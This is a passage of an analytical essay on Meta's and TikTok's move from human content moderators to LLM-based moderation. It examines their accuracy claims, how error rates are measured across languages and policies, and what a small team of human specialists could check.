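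Training costs more than the first round of reading. It is also the easiest expense for a company to cut unnoticed, because untrained checkers would still produce 48,000 labels. Later rounds need less training, and the cost of reading the samples stays the same however many posts the platform has.

Meta's users produce hundreds of billions of posts and other items each quarter. Reviewing even 100 billion of them by hand, at 30 seconds each, would take almost two million full-time reviewers.

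Meta outsourced the posts that people did read to save on wages. At this pace, a reviewer on $15 an hour costs about 12 cents per post, and one on $2 an hour costs less than 2 cents. An LLM can be cheaper still. Dobi and colleagues report that using one to label samples at Pinterest cut operating costs to less than a tenth and took about a fifteenth of the time, with decisions of comparable quality. People at Pinterest still write the policy descriptions and check the model against their own labels.

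### From assistant to replacement

Meta first presented LLMs as a way to help its reviewers. According to the radio station WYSU (2025), the company wrote in May 2025 that LLMs were beginning to outperform people in "select policy areas". Meta was also using them to remove posts from the review queue when it was "highly confident" that the posts broke no rules, which left reviewers more time for the rest.

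On 19 March 2026, Meta announced in *Boosting Your Support and Safety on Meta's Apps With AI* (Meta, 2026) that it would deploy more advanced AI over the next few years and rely less on outside vendors. It would do so only where the new systems had consistently done better than its existing methods. People would still decide appeals by users whose accounts Meta had disabled. The software would take over repetitive reviews of graphic content, which is the kind of replacement most likely to protect the remaining staff.

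The early results in the announcement were impressive. One system stopped 5,000 attempts a day to steal login details that no review team had caught. Another caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as the review teams, with over 60% fewer mistakes. The other examples concerned impersonation, stolen accounts and fraudulent advertising, and none concerned hate speech. Recognising a fake shop by its web address and implausible prices is different from deciding whether "globalists" means Jews, so these results are weak evidence of how well the systems would recognise coded hate.

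*Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (heise, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that by June, LLMs had taken over about half of the requests that used to go to human reviewers. For certain types of content, Meta planned to raise the share above 90% by the end of the year. *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026) presents this as a share of all review staff. The plan does not support that, because a company could automate 90% of reviews of one type of content and keep most of its reviewers for others.

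The people who spoke to the Financial Times expected savings of billions of dollars, which would help pay for Meta's investments in AI. Meta denied that cost was the motive. Staff complained that the rollout was too fast, that the models blocked or hid harmless posts, and that there were too few measures of performance. Meta rejected these complaints.

In May, Meta cut 8,000 of its own employees, including members of the teams that deal with abuse, according to APC's *Meta’s AI ambitions and platform integrity in South Asia*. A month earlier, Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026) had reported redundancies among outsourced workers in Kenya. RMIT describes the Kenyan workers as annotators, so their redundancies probably reduced the supply of human labels more than the number of moderators.

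In November, Meta employees told the Guardian that "skeleton teams" now ran content moderation. Some teams had lost half or two thirds of their staff, according to the Guardian article, quoted by Heer (2026) in *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push*. The employees said that the AI handled nuance poorly, especially outside English, and removed legitimate posts. One employee tried to contact some teams about a problem and found that they no longer existed, according to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*.

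These accounts are good evidence of disorder inside the company, but the employees could not measure the error rate from their own experience. The outside evidence is also limited. *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026) reports that the group Repro Uncensored recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026, which is about six times the monthly rate. Some of the rise could be due to more people knowing about the group and reporting to it, and the figures don't show how many takedowns were mistakes.

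### "13 percent fewer mistakes"

Meta told the Guardian that in its latest tests the new systems made 13% fewer mistakes than people on average and found 10% more violations. If both figures hold for hate speech, Meta has a strong case for the change, but it has not published enough about the tests for an outsider to know whether the figures hold.

The percentages compare the AI with human reviewers, so they don't measure how well either performs in absolute terms. Suppose 1,000 posts break the rules, and human reviewers find 600 of them and wrongly remove 100 harmless posts. An AI that met Meta's description would find 660 and wrongly remove 87. But the description would also be true if the reviewers had found only 300 violations and the AI found 330, leaving 670 online. It is also unclear whether "mistakes" covers only wrongful removals or includes missed violations.

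#### Who was right when they disagreed?

Meta needs reference labels to count mistakes. It writes that it compares the AI's decisions with those of its "most experienced reviewers". If these reviewers also supplied the reference labels for the 13% figure, the "humans" who made more mistakes were presumably ordinary reviewers, many of them contractors with seconds to decide. The AI may well be better than they are, but this would not show that it is better than a trained person who has two minutes and can read the thread.

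The reference labels can also hide mistakes. According to heise, Meta trained the models partly on people's past decisions in appeals. If experienced reviewers have always read a certain code as harmless, the model learns to do the same. Its answer then matches the reference label, and the test counts the missed hate speech as a success. Specialists from outside the company would have to relabel some of the posts to find such errors.

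#### Which posts went into the average?

Meta's figure and the employees' complaints about errors outside English could both be correct, because an average can improve while the results for some users get much worse. Suppose human reviewers make 1,000,000 decisions, a tenth of them in smaller languages, with an error rate of 5% in every language. They make 50,000 mistakes, including 5,000 in the smaller languages. An AI that made 13% fewer mistakes on the same decisions would make 43,500. If its error rate in the larger languages were 3.7%, about 10,000 of those mistakes would be in the smaller languages, twice as many as the human reviewers made.

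The same can happen across policies, where a large improvement on spam and nudity could outweigh a decline on Holocaust denial. Meta could settle this by publishing error rates for each policy in each major language, with the number of posts tested. Small differences take many posts to detect. If people are wrong in 10% of cases and the AI in 8.7%, a test that gave each a separate sample would need about 7,900 posts per sample to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It would usually need fewer posts if both judged the same ones.

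#### Which model was it?

The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* reports that Meta had been using Google's Gemini for moderation but told staff to switch to its own Muse Spark. In June, Meta gave the Financial Times the same two percentages that it gave the Guardian in November as the result of its latest tests. The newer tests may have produced identical figures by chance, or Meta may have repeated the old ones. Either way, a reader can't tell which model the figures describe, and a test of one model doesn't show how well the other performs.

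### What Meta's regular reports add

Meta publishes one relevant accuracy figure, the precision of its removals. Its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts precision at the end of June at around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, so roughly one removal in 11 or 12 was wrong. According to Meta's *Precision* (2025), the estimate comes from people labelling samples of removed posts in several languages. Sometimes two people label a post, and a third decides if they disagree.

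This is a proper sample check, but it covers only posts that Meta acted on, so it can't show whether the AI finds more violations. The published figure also combines decisions by people and software across most policies. Meta first released global precision data in December 2025, in its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025*, so the series is too short for a comparison with the years before LLMs.

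Meta also stresses that it wrongly removes less than 0.1% of everything people post. The percentage is small because nearly all posts are harmless and nobody tries to remove them. With 200 billion posts in a quarter, 0.1% would be 200 million mistakes.

The closest published measure of missed violations is prevalence, the share of views that go to posts that break the rules. On Facebook, the prevalence of nudity and sexual activity fell from 0.10–0.11% at the end of 2025 to 0.07–0.08% in the second quarter of 2026, and Meta credits LLMs for the fall. However, Meta had announced in March, in its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), that the next reports would reflect the use of AI to measure prevalence, so part of the fall could come from a change in how Meta labels the samples.

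In the same March report, the measured prevalence of nudity and sexual activity on Instagram rose by about half, from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%. Meta attributed the apparent rise to better reviewer training and workflow changes, which had altered the labels. If training can change a measurement this much for nudity, which is mostly visible, it could plausibly matter more for coded hate.

Replacing the people who measure is riskier than replacing those who review, because then nobody has an independent estimate of the errors. The risk is greater because harmful content is rare. In an example from Dobi and colleagues, the true prevalence is 0.1%, and an LLM has a recall of 90% and wrongly counts only 0.1% of harmless views as harmful. The measured prevalence is 0.19%, almost double the true figure. Pinterest therefore compares its model with the majority vote of three people before using it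 for a new policy, and continues to check random subsamples afterwards. Using AI for measurement is reasonable with these checks.

### TikTok's cuts

TikTok announced plans in August 2025 to lay off hundreds of moderators in London. *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI* (Elton, 2026) reports that the company defends the cuts by saying software already does most of the moderation. TikTok removed more than 188 million videos in the second quarter of 2026, over 97% of them with automated detection. Lynda Ouazar, who moderated for the company for three years, told Elton that human moderators protect the public from what the software lets through.

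The 97% figure leaves out harmful videos that nobody found, so it isn't an answer to Ouazar's point. It also doesn't show how hard the remaining cases were. Just under 3% of 188 million is more than five million videos in three months, and those may include much of what software handles worst. TikTok could support its case better by reporting how many harmful videos people find in random samples of what stayed online, before and after the cuts.

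TikTok and Meta both cite results to defend automation. TikTok reports how much of the work software did, while Meta compares how well software and people did it. Meta's comparison is the right one to make, but the company hasn't published enough for others to check it.

### Would keeping the reviewers be better?

Charles Arthur, whom Heer quotes, says people object when moderators suffer trauma and object again when AI replaces them. A person can reasonably hold both objections, wanting fewer people to watch videos of abuse but still wanting a trained reader to decide whether a comment about "globalists" is antisemitic. Most text posts with coded hate carry less risk of trauma than graphic videos, although reading hatred all day is also a strain, particularly for people it targets.

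The old system also worked badly for many users. *Meta Returns to Kenya's High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia* (Gathimba, 2026) describes the murder of Meareg Amare, a Tigrayan chemistry professor, in November 2021. Facebook posts had accused him of links to a rebel group, and commenters had urged others to act quickly. His son and two other petitioners are suing Meta in Kenya, alleging that its algorithms amplified hatred during the war in Tigray. The case is separate from the moderators' cases and was due back in court on 12 November 2026. The murder happened while Meta still relied on human reviewers, so it can't be blamed on their replacement.

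Meta says its new systems work in the languages of 98% of people online, whereas it previously covered about 80 languages. Even a mediocre model could be a large improvement in a language for which Meta had no reviewers, but those are also the languages in which Meta is least likely to have anyone who can check the model. APC warns that weaker safety teams will do the most damage in places such as South Asia, where Meta's earlier failures have led to persecution offline. That is a good reason to hire checkers there first, but a weaker reason to keep every reviewer in languages where the software demonstrably does better.

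Software errors can also spread faster than human errors. A thousand reviewers will usually misread a post in different ways, and some will get it right, but one model is likely to make much the same mistake on every similar post. In the last quarter of 2025, according to Meta, a bug briefly more than doubled the number of wrongful removals. Meta noticed and reported it, so a sudden failure like this can be short-lived if someone is still checking. But if a model has never recognised a particular code, there is no sudden change to notice.

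### What 48 checkers could do

If a platform hired 48 trained specialists, two for each official EU language, and they spent half their time labelling, they could check about 619,000 posts a year, or around 2,150 a month in each language. This assumes two minutes per label and two labels per post. At $80,000 each, their salaries would total less than $4 million a year. Meta's reported savings are in the billions, so the salaries would equal less than 0.4% of them.

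This would be enough to measure precision well. Every month, the two specialists in each language could check 385 removed posts for each of five policies, which would give each estimate a margin of error of about five percentage points. They could also catch sudden failures. If wrongful removals doubled on a platform with 91% precision, precision would fall to about 83%. A sample of roughly 140 removed posts would usually reveal the drop, and one specialist could read those in under five hours.

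Recall is much harder to estimate. At the base rate of 0.29% found on Twitter in 2022, two specialists who spent a whole year reading randomly sampled posts would see about 75 hateful ones, fewer than the roughly 96 needed for a margin of error of ten percentage points. Favouring posts with high classifier scores would save time but work badly for coded hate, so the specialists should also draw posts from outside groups and user reports.

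A small staff would also miss rare new codes. If a code appeared in one of every 100,000 posts in a language, the two specialists, who read about 26,000 random posts a year, would probably not see it. A thousand reviewers who each read 1,000 posts a day would see it about ten times a day, although most of them might not recognise it. After cutting those reviewers, the platform could make up for some of the lost chances to discover codes by paying researchers to search extremist forums and by letting its specialists follow up suspicious posts outside the random sample.

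48 people also could not decide the appeals that EU law does not allow software to decide alone. If they did no checking and spent half their time on appeals, at two minutes each, they could decide about 1.2 million a year, a tiny fraction of those Europeans make. A platform therefore needs a separate, much larger appeals staff, who could also report unfamiliar codes to the specialists.

Meta says it plans to strengthen its own team of experts while it cuts outside vendors. Many of its most experienced reviewers presumably learned by reviewing ordinary posts. If software takes over that work, Meta will have to train new specialists another way, and it will need them most when language has changed since the model was trained.
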